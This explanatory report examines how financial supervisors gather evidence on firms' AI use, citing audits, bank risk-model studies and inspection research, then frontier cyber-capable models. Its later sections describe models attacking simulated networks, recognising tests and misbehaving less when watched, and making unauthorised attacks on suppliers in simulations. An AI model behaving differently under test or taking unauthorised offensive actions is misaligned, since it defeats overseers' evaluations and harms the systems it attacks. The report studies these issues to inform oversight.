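New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Each year they must hire an independent auditor, who calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity and compares these rates using "impact ratios". The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website.

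New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. It reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

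These are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists four areas: the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. "Potential" means that the Comptroller's staff saw signs of a breach, but no one is known to have established whether there was one. The department declined to investigate all of the cases fully, though it may look at some. Even if only six were real, the city would have missed at least five.

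Both groups of reviewers looked at the same companies, so the difference probably came from how carefully they looked. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. As far as the two accounts show, neither group tested a hiring tool, so there may be more faults that can't be found from paperwork.

The comparison also leaves out the companies most likely to have broken the law. The department found its 32 companies in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them from their posted audits, so an employer that ignored the law and posted nothing could not be included. The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

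The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't reassuring, because most complaints may never reach the department, and it declined to study why it received so few. It did agree to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

This is the most direct evidence on AI, but it is better evidence of the department's weak checking than of how often employers mislead. A bank supervisor with experienced examiners might have done better. Still, a supervisor should give a published audit little weight until somebody competent has read it.

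The city has a similar problem with its own AI. City & State (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which dealt with the city's reliance on agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. A spokesperson answered that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. As with incident reports, a record could mean more tools or better reporting.

### Tools that employers don't know about

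A firm can answer questions honestly and still be wrong, because its staff have not told it what AI they use. The software company WalkMe surveyed over 1,000 American workers in 2025, and 48.8% admitted hiding their use of AI at work to avoid being judged (Fortune, 2025). The figure was 53.4% among top executives, who are often accountable for a firm's AI.

Other surveys point the same way. In a survey of 2,000 British employees by the training technology company Cornerstone, 63% used AI at least weekly. HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’* reports that 81% of those users, or about half of all the employees, did not always disclose it. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that the software company PagerDuty found 66% of office professionals had used AI tools for work despite thinking those tools were not permitted.

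The three figures measure different things. An employee who doesn't mention using a chatbot to tidy up an email would count in Cornerstone's figure, but would count in PagerDuty's only if they believed the tool was prohibited. All three companies sell workplace software or training and may benefit from the impression that employers have lost track of AI. The surveys also rely on self-reports, although employees probably have less reason to hide their habits from an outside pollster than from their manager. Hidden use is clearly common, but none of the figures is specific to finance, so they cannot show how common it is at banks.

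A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests how far employees' use of personal AI tools could distort a supervisory survey. According to Fortune (2025), only 40% of the companies studied had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. At least half of the companies therefore had staff using AI without a company subscription. A finance director at one of them could check the firm's contracts, find no AI and honestly tell a supervisor that the firm didn't use it. The percentages are rough because the study drew on interviews at 52 organisations, replies from 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects.

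A thematic review would probably miss this use too, because employees don't write policies or minutes about tools they are hiding. An examiner could find some of it in network logs, but not what employees do on their own phones. Colleagues may well know about it, but few would think it worth reporting to a regulator.

Threatening to discipline staff may make firms' accounts of their AI use less accurate. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for unapproved AI use, although only 21% of workers said they had ever been warned about AI policy and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. A supervisor could instead ask firms to survey their staff anonymously and submit the results alongside the official list of AI systems. A large difference between the two would be a good reason to visit the firm.

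### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have sent supervisors figures from their own risk models for decades, so researchers can compare what banks predicted with what happened. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) makes this comparison for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reported its "value at risk", a trading loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates would exceed them about 0.63 times a quarter.

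How often losses exceeded the banks' reported figure changed greatly over time. It happened 0.09 times a quarter in 2002–2006, so a supervisor who had checked the figures in 2006 would have found nothing wrong. In 2007–2009, when the financial crisis struck, it happened 1.52 times a quarter. The overall average of 0.54 hides this change and makes the banks look slightly cautious.

To test whether banks had under-reported or the crisis had simply surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own usual record. Banks with less equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, had more breaches. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, about twice the overall average.

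Banks have a strong incentive to underreport their value at risk, because supervisors use it to set how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank's true one-day value at risk is $50 million. The rules multiplied this by √10 to scale it to ten days, then by at least three, so the bank would need at least $474 million of capital. If it reports $40 million instead, the minimum falls by $95 million to $379 million. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, its losses will then exceed the reported figure on about two days a quarter, or eight a year. Supervisors raise the multiplier once a bank has had five such days in a year, so they would probably catch this bank, but by then it might find capital easier to raise.

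Bad models could also produce this pattern if they happened to deteriorate just as banks ran short of capital. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of the five-breach line. A bank that has just crossed it already faces much of the extra scrutiny that breaches bring, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with a bad model would also be more likely to cross the line and keep having breaches, but the main results held after the researchers controlled for earlier breaches. The sample is small, but under-reporting is the most convincing explanation.

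Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a similar bias in German banks' estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. From 2007, large banks could use their own models for these estimates, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so some loans moved to the new system years before others. This made it possible to compare two banks' estimates of the probability that the same company would default within a year, when only one of the banks could reduce its capital requirement by estimating low.

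For the same company in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined required capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that someone at the banks knew the loans were risky. But they did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new system, and the bias was worse in loans made after the reform. The banks may have understated risk without anyone entering a false number. A bank with over a hundred models and thousands of settings has many defensible choices, and its staff may have preferred the ones that required less capital.

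Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Three research designs thus connect lower risk estimates to the benefit a bank gets from them, and ignorance alone would not explain that connection.

These studies are a close parallel for AI in lending, because they concern statistical models that banks built and supervisors approved. They suggest that approval doesn't prove a model's output is unbiased. But the size of the error doesn't carry over to AI surveys, because a bank's answers there don't normally change its capital requirement, so it has less to gain from flattering ones. The incentive to give flattering answers would grow if supervisors tied controls to firms' own ratings, as MAS has proposed, because a bank could then save work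 by rating a system as low-risk.

False claims about AI may also go uncorrected for longer. Trading losses show up within a day and loan defaults often within a year or two, but if a lender falsely claims that staff review every refusal, later events won't necessarily expose the claim. Supervisors could use the German study's method and look at what a firm does when its own money is at stake. If a lender describes its credit model as reliable but pays staff to reassess every large loan by hand, it probably has doubts that it hasn't reported.

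### What changes after an inspection

Italy's central bank inspects small cooperative banks without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studied inspections made between 2010 and 2017. In an average year, 143 banks were eligible and the central bank inspected 77 banks. A computer program ranked the eligible banks, and the number of available inspectors determined how far down the list inspections went. The study found no sign that banks higher on the list were in worse condition, so the eligible banks that were not inspected make a fair comparison group.

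A team of about five inspectors could read internal credit files and the bank's emails with borrowers. Inspected banks then increased the stock of loans they classified as non-performing by about 3.6% relative to the comparison group, almost all of it within one quarter. The inspectors' arrival had not made borrowers less able to repay, so the banks had probably been classifying some bad loans as good.

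Inspectors can force a bank to reclassify a loan, so the increase partly reflects their opinion, and it includes only the loans they caught. The 3.6% is therefore an estimate of how much an inspection corrected, not how much the banks had misreported. The visits also made board members more likely to leave and led banks to hire more staff for supervision and control.

The central bank also added about seven banks to each year's plan by hand, for example because a whistleblower had come forward. A tip can thus lead inspectors to a bank that the program would have skipped.

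*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, compares on-site inspections of large banks with desk-based "targeted reviews", which are close to thematic reviews. It covers two ECB campaigns on loans for offices, shops and other commercial property. The ECB inspected 22 banks and reviewed another 15, while 44 had neither. The outcome measure was the coverage ratio, the money a bank has set aside for losses as a percentage of its bad loans.

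The inspected banks' coverage ratios rose by 12 to 14 percentage points compared with banks that had neither an inspection nor a desk-based review, and the effect lasted at least two years. After desk-based reviews, the average rise was below four points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an initial improvement faded after two quarters. The inspected banks received an average of 13 or 14 required or recommended measures each, compared with five for the reviewed banks, which may explain much of the difference.

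The ECB chose these banks by risk, not at random, so something else about them may have contributed to the result. A higher coverage ratio also shows that a bank became more cautious, not that it reported more truthfully. But the result fits what happened in Australia, where APRA found weaknesses that ASIC had already described to the whole industry. Reviews can spot a problem at many firms, but supervisors probably need to visit to get it fixed.

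Software may offer a cheaper way to challenge what firms report. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that when Brazil's central bank acted on the output of its supervisory technology, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. A similar system for AI could flag lenders whose refusal rates jump without an obvious reason, but lenders would have to submit their models' decisions in a common format.

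AI would be harder to inspect than loans in one respect. A widely used definition counts a loan as bad once it is more than 90 days overdue, but no comparable rule determines when a firm has monitored a model badly. Firms would therefore have more room to dispute inspectors' findings, and two inspectors might disagree about the same model.

### When firms pay their own auditors

Supervisors who cannot visit every firm may ask firms to hire outside auditors, as New York City does. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this can fail and how to improve it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator. It covered two industrial regions and included all 473 factories there that had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm.

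Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. The rules required auditors to be qualified and to recertify every two years, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't take them.

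The researchers sent independent technicians to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported 7% of factories as over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the technicians found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, the technicians found about 44% of readings over the limit. Auditors had falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant, or roughly two-thirds of those over the limit.

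The researchers had randomly assigned half of the factories to a new system with four changes. They chose each factory's auditor at random. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

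Auditors' false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same auditors were more truthful at factories in the new system than at those still paying them directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories in the new system, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out if they didn't.

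The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A supervisor that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

When a firm hires its own AI auditor, the auditor is in much the same position as those in Gujarat and may lose the client by reporting a bad impact ratio for a hiring tool. But technicians can repeat a pollution measurement with standard equipment, whereas a second AI auditor needs the same data, model version and method as the first. Two honest AI auditors could therefore reach different results. Supervisors would have to decide on the test and secure access to the data before they could reward accuracy. They could already assign auditors and pay them from a levy on firms, if the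 law allowed it.

### The five channels compared

The studies cover only some of the channels directly, so the table also draws on the AI cases in earlier sections.

| Channel | Who chooses what is seen | Can it catch ignorance? | Can it catch concealment? | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | The supervisor asks, but the firm writes the answers | Only if the firm admits it | Rarely | Up to hundreds of firms | Months, with up to two years between editions | Flattering answers and missing firms |
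| Thematic review | The supervisor requests papers that the firm wrote | Sometimes, through missing papers or recorded faults | Sometimes, if papers contradict answers | Often a dozen to a few dozen firms | Months to a year before publication | Firms that record their faults look worse |
| On-site examination | The supervisor | Yes, if its staff run tests | Often, if records survive | A few firms a year | Weeks once it starts, but years between visits | Large or suspected firms are overrepresented |
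| Incident report | The firm, within a legal definition | No, because the firm must first notice | Rarely | Every firm with a duty to report, but only events it notices | Hours to weeks after discovery | Firms with better monitoring report more |
| Whistleblower | An employee | Sometimes, if staff know what managers don't | Yes | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Fearful or well-paid staff stay silent |

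Examinations have the best record of correcting what firms report but reach the fewest firms, while surveys reach the most firms but have the worst record. A supervisor can get more from both by asking every firm the same questions and then checking some of the answers itself.

### What a claim is worth

A made-up example shows how much checking adds. Suppose 30% of 1,000 firms lack a control, such as monthly monitoring of their credit models. Of those firms, 70% claim to have it. Of the firms that have it, 95% claim it, and the rest misread the question or don't answer. In an examination, 20% of firms without the control pass by mistake, and 90% of firms with it pass.

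| Result | Firms without the control | Firms with it | Chance that the control is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have it | 210 | 665 | 24% |
| Doesn't claim it | 90 | 35 | 72% |
| Passes an examination | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Fails an examination | 240 | 70 | 77% |

A firm's claim that it has the control lowers the chance that the control is missing only slightly, from 30% to 24% (210 out of 875). If the firm also passes an examination, the chance falls to about 9% (60 out of 690). The absence of a claim is much more informative, because it raises the chance to 72%.

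If a share *m* of firms lacks the control, and a share *a* of those firms and a share *b* of the others claim to have it, the chance that a firm claiming the control lacks it is *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*). The claim is useful only if *a* is well below *b*. If every firm claimed the control, *a* and *b* would be equal and the chance would stay at *m*, which is 30% here.

The 70% is invented, but it isn't absurdly high, because auditors in Gujarat hid about two-thirds of violations. The 30% may be too low for some controls, since only around half of British firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI in 2026. If half of all firms lacked a control, there would be a 42% chance that it was missing after a firm claimed to have it, and an 18% chance after the firm passed an examination.

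A supervisor can't examine all 875 firms that claim the control, but it could examine a random sample. In this example, about 27% of the sample would fail. That figure includes some sound firms that failed by mistake and leaves out some weak ones that passed. The supervisor can correct for both errors if it knows how often they happen. Here, examinations fail 80% of weak firms and 10% of sound ones, so an estimated (27 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 24%, of the claims are false. The margin of error would be about 18 percentage points with a sample of 50 firms and about nine with 200. Choosing the largest or most suspicious firms would make the estimate unreliable, because they may not resemble the rest.

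The calculation assumes that a firm making a false claim is no more likely to pass an examination than a firm that admits its weakness. But a firm that makes a false claim on a form may also prepare a convincing file. Examiners who test the model themselves should be harder to fool than those who read the file.

### Several channels, one source

Evidence from three channels can all come from one supplier. Suppose the lender reports in a survey that its rented credit model has passed a bias test, a thematic review finds the same test recorded in committee minutes, and an examiner sees a certificate in the lender's files. The survey answer and the minutes were both based on the certificate, which came from the supplier.

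These three claims all repeat one statement by the supplier, so if the supplier ran the test badly, all three are wrong. Together they lower the chance that the control was missing from 30% to 24%, no more than one claim would. Three independent claims, each as reliable as the claim in the example above, would lower it to 24%, then 19%, then 15%.

The same mistake can happen across firms. If 50 lenders rent the same model and each reports that it has passed a bias test, a survey will show 50 tested models when there may have been only one test. This could be a large problem because British firms rely heavily on suppliers' assurances.

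Supervisors can guard against this by asking where each piece of evidence came from and whether it would have looked different if the supplier had been wrong. The minutes and the certificate would have looked the same, but the lender's own records of which borrowers repaid might have looked different, as might the results of an examiner's test on last year's applications. Complaints from refused applicants could also count as a separate source, although applicants seldom know why a model refused them.

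A statement's origin can be hard to trace. The bank's supplier may have built its product on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, and may be repeating what that developer published about its own tests. The bank's supervisor could then trace the claim to the developer, which it does not supervise.

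## Why frontier AI capabilities escape these channels

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. An attacker could use such a model against any bank, even one that doesn't use Mythos itself. This is frontier capability risk, the risk of severe harm from what an advanced model can do, even if its developer has not released it. Financial supervisors use all five channels to learn how firms use AI, so the channels are poorly suited to finding out what harm a model could cause those firms.

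### Supervisors see the bank, not the developer

Supervisors reacted quickly to Mythos, mostly by asking banks about it. By mid-April ECB staff were gathering information on the model so they could question banks about their preparations, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Business Standard's *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026) reported that they planned to ask these questions through their regular contacts with bank staff, whereas American authorities had called in top managers. In Britain, an industry group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

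Three weeks later the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury published a less reassuring joint statement on the FCA's website. They warned that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost, and that firms that had neglected basic security were likely to become "progressively more exposed". The two statements don't contradict each other, because an industry can be prepared on the whole while some of its members are not. But the April verdict was the industry's assessment of itself, two weeks after the model's announcement.

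Banks that could try Mythos learned more about their own security than banks that could not. Large American banks had early access, and by May they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems, according to Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Euro area banks had no access, which the ECB's Frank Elderson called "not an excuse for inaction". it-daily's *Banks worried* reports that German banks therefore could not test which vulnerabilities the model would find. If a supervisor asked one of them whether it was ready for Mythos, the bank could describe its defences but could not say whether they would withstand an attack using the model.

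In July the ECB told the largest euro area banks to submit action plans against such attacks by 31 October, according to Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026). The supervisor can later check the bank against its plan, but until then the plan only records what the bank tells the supervisor it intends to do.

At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief FSB members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Anthropic is outside the supervisory perimeter, yet it had information that supervisors needed, and they would have had no general right to demand it if the company had refused.

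When a bank rents a frontier model, its supervisor learns about the model through the bank's contract. British firms had already admitted how little they understand their suppliers' systems. In Australia, APRA found that AI increasingly comes built into other software, so a bank may be unable to tell which general-purpose model the software uses or assess that model's security. APRA expects firms to map their whole AI supply chain, which would show who built a model but not what it can do.

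In its April letter, APRA named Mythos and said it was discussing the cyber threat with industry. It also planned "AI supplier engagement", which could bring it closer to developers than questioning banks would. The letter does not specify which suppliers APRA will approach or whether it will ask for their test results, and a supplier that talks voluntarily can choose what to show. APRA calls its rules "technology and vendor agnostic". It therefore does not have to rewrite them for every new model, but the rules also give it no particular reason to look again when a much more capable one appears.

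International guidance has the same limit. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The part on suppliers covers performance, transparency, data quality, concentration and business continuity, according to Orrick (2026). A bank could check all of these for its customer-service chatbot and still not know whether a criminal could use the same model to break into its payment system. The FSB acknowledged that it did not design the practices for the recent risks from frontier models, though it said some of the practices would help.

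### A capability can exist before a product does

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its own risk scale, in an unreleased model called Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "High".

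A survey of every bank in the world would have found nobody using Astra. Thematic reviewers would have found no papers about it, and examiners would have had no system to test. The firms had no incident to report. An OpenAI employee could have told an authority, but might not have thought to contact a financial supervisor. The outside world learned of the possible danger because OpenAI chose to announce it.

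A model can also cause harm before it is released. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but the models involved were unreleased too. Someone could also steal an unreleased model.

Specialist testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published its own safety report, with a Critical rating, on 17 November. The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A bank supervisor who relied on public information therefore saw OpenAI's assessment before the institute's independent evidence.

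### A two-year survey and an eight-month jump

The Bank of England and the FCA published editions of their survey in November 2024 and October 2026. When the 2024 edition came out, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

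The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version later did better and also finished "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten it.

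| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, industrial systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
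| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are few, so luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but it cannot easily explain the results on Zero Energy. A model with a 75% success rate would have only a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.75^12). According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

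According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the test network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, but the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most corporate networks. It also reports that the models had no internet access or passwords, but that a setup error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended.

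The error makes the result weaker evidence that the models could get into a company from outside. It matters less for the comparison with April, because The Last Ones also started the attacker inside the network. The test had no human defenders, which is a bigger limitation for banks because they employ people to notice intruders. The test does not show whether either model could have stayed hidden from those people.

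Even the specialists had expected slower progress. The institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the two years between surveys, doubling every eight months would mean an eightfold increase, and doubling every 4.7 months a 34-fold one. A supervisor who planned for the first rate would badly underestimate models' capabilities if the second held, although longer tasks don't translate directly into more damage.

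Firms filled in the 2026 survey in July, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. The results came out on 26 October, and less than three weeks later the institute observed GPT-6.2 Astra solving it every time. A monthly survey would keep up better with how banks use AI, but it wouldn't have revealed this change in capability, because the banks had not done anything differently.

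### What a test can miss

Passing a hacking test shows that a model can do the task under the test conditions, but failing shows only that it did not succeed with the time, tools and instructions the testers gave it. Thesis9 reports that the institute described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

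Test results depend heavily on how long a model can work and how many attempts it gets. In April, the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens. At its 30% success rate, a tester who tried once would probably see a failure, while an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A real bank might notice the first attempt and block the rest, but an attacker can also try five different banks.

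The choice of test can also change how capable a model appears. GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the security company Irregular tested it on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the most difficult, labelled "Elite". Because it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A supervisor who read only the Zero Energy report could conclude that Astra can solve the hardest tests, while one who read only Irregular's could conclude that it can't.

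Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusals make the public product safer, but a bank that tested its defences with that product might see mostly refusals and underestimate the model. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version with fewer refusals, according to Thesis9, and a thief who stole the model could try to remove its safeguards.

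Models also increasingly recognise tests. Jacob Coxon called this a daily part of working with them. In its October investigation of how Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, the AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved in general, or only when a situation looks like a test.

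An invented example shows how the second explanation could mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't detect that it is being tested and in 2% when it does. If it detects 10% of its tests, the testers will measure misbehaviour in about 18% of cases. If a later version detects 80%, they will measure about 6%. The published figure would fall by two-thirds even though the model behaves no better outside the laboratory.

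A model that recognises a test could also attack more freely because it thinks the target isn't real, which would push the results the other way. The AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That is worrying, but the rate might be different against real suppliers. When a test measures hacking ability, the main concern is that a model will deliberately do worse. That could explain a future failure, though not the Zero Energy successes.

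### Why an honest report doesn't settle it

A penalty or a whistleblower might expose a capability that a developer is hiding, but not one that nobody at the company knows about. The lender with the unread monitoring reports is ignorant too, but its supervisor can recalculate an error rate from last year's loans. No existing record shows what a new model can do, so someone has to run experiments to find out, and they could always run more.

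A developer's own knowledge of its model can be very recent. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded only "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, SiliconANGLE reported. A supervisor who had asked the day before might have received a more reassuring answer, which could have been completely honest. OpenAI was still testing Astra and had not established that it had such capabilities.

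Developers can also overstate what their models do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. The institute's results partly support both sides. Mythos Preview could take over a small network, but GPT-5.5 matched its first score of three in ten. A rule that punished only understatement would encourage developers to label everything dangerous, and supervisors would find it harder to know which warnings to act on.

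### How well supervisors know AI themselves

Supervisors need some experience with AI to make sense of such results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes a survey of 130 central banks, regulators and other financial authorities. Only 20% described their own use of AI as advanced, half the share among financial firms. Another 33% were running pilots, and the rest were exploring AI or barely using it. In rich countries, 33% of authorities were at an advanced stage, compared with about 10% elsewhere.

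Few authorities use AI to supervise firms' cyber risk and resilience, the kind of supervision that Mythos made urgent. About 19% were using or piloting it for this purpose, and only three of the 106 that answered had fully deployed it. Almost a quarter of authorities used no general-purpose AI models. Supervisors who have never used a chatbot will probably find it harder to judge the results of tests of its hacking ability, though using one doesn't teach them how to run those tests.

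Authorities also collect little information from the industry.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |

The Cambridge survey's 24% seems inconsistent with the FSB's 2025 finding that a large majority of its respondents gathered some data on adoption, but the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. The FSB surveyed mostly authorities from large economies, while 61% of those in the Cambridge survey came from emerging and developing ones. Only two of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey were from North America, so it provides almost no evidence about American supervisors.

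Participation in the survey was voluntary, so the actual situation may be worse than the results show. But the survey closed before Mythos appeared, and some authorities may have started collecting data since.

The authorities seem to know what they lack. Nearly half named training (48%) and talent (47%) as obstacles to using AI, and 79% wanted investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments. The most common view among authorities, held by 38%, was that the regulated firm should bear primary responsibility for AI, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers agreed. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reported the Cambridge researchers' warning that this principle becomes harder to apply when an outside supplier provides and manages a more autonomous system.

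### The case for leaving capabilities to specialists

Many supervisors could reply that testing frontier models isn't their job. A bank needs to install security updates, restrict access to its systems and keep good logs whether an attacker's model succeeds in three attempts out of ten or six out of ten. The AI Security Institute recommended these basics after testing Mythos, and experts also stressed them in Central Banking's *Busting Mythos*, which drew on conversations with about a dozen European authorities. A supervisor can check such defences without knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos.

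Specialist institutes are also much better at testing frontier AI. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and its work extends to chemistry and biology, where a bank supervisor would have little to contribute. If financial authorities each built their own version of Zero Energy, they would compete for the same few experts and repeat much of each other's work. The British authorities have already divided the work this way. Their joint statement introduced no new expectations for firms and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre for technical guidance.

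This is a strong argument against financial supervisors running their own laboratories, but a weaker reason for them to ignore the results. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices and had passed an expert review of its design, yet both Astra models got through. Human defenders might have stopped them, but supervisors can no longer assume that a bank is safe because it has done the basics. They need to know how capable attackers' tools have become to decide how quickly a bank must fix a flaw and whether a plan written two months earlier is still good enough.

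The institute cannot make that decision for them, because it has no authority over banks. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from the Bocconi University think tank IEP@BU, proposed that ECB supervisors lead a one-off check of banks' defences with outside technical help, if possible from Anthropic. This would combine knowledge of the model with authority over the banks, but supervisors would be relying on a developer to help them judge a danger that its product had made worse.

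A division of labour therefore seems sensible, provided that specialists' findings reach supervisors in time and supervisors know enough about their banks to use them. Few supervisors meet the second condition. Only 15 of the 115 authorities in the Cambridge survey were collecting data on AI-related cyber risks and defences, so most would have struggled to tell which of their banks to worry about after a result like Zero Energy.

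## What would have to change to supervise frontier developers

A bank supervisor can ask a bank how it would withstand an attack using Mythos, but the supervisor can't order Anthropic to show it the next model. Some public body would need that power, and the five channels would have to cover models that have no customers yet. Parts of such a system already exist, mostly as voluntary agreements or under laws that have only just taken effect.

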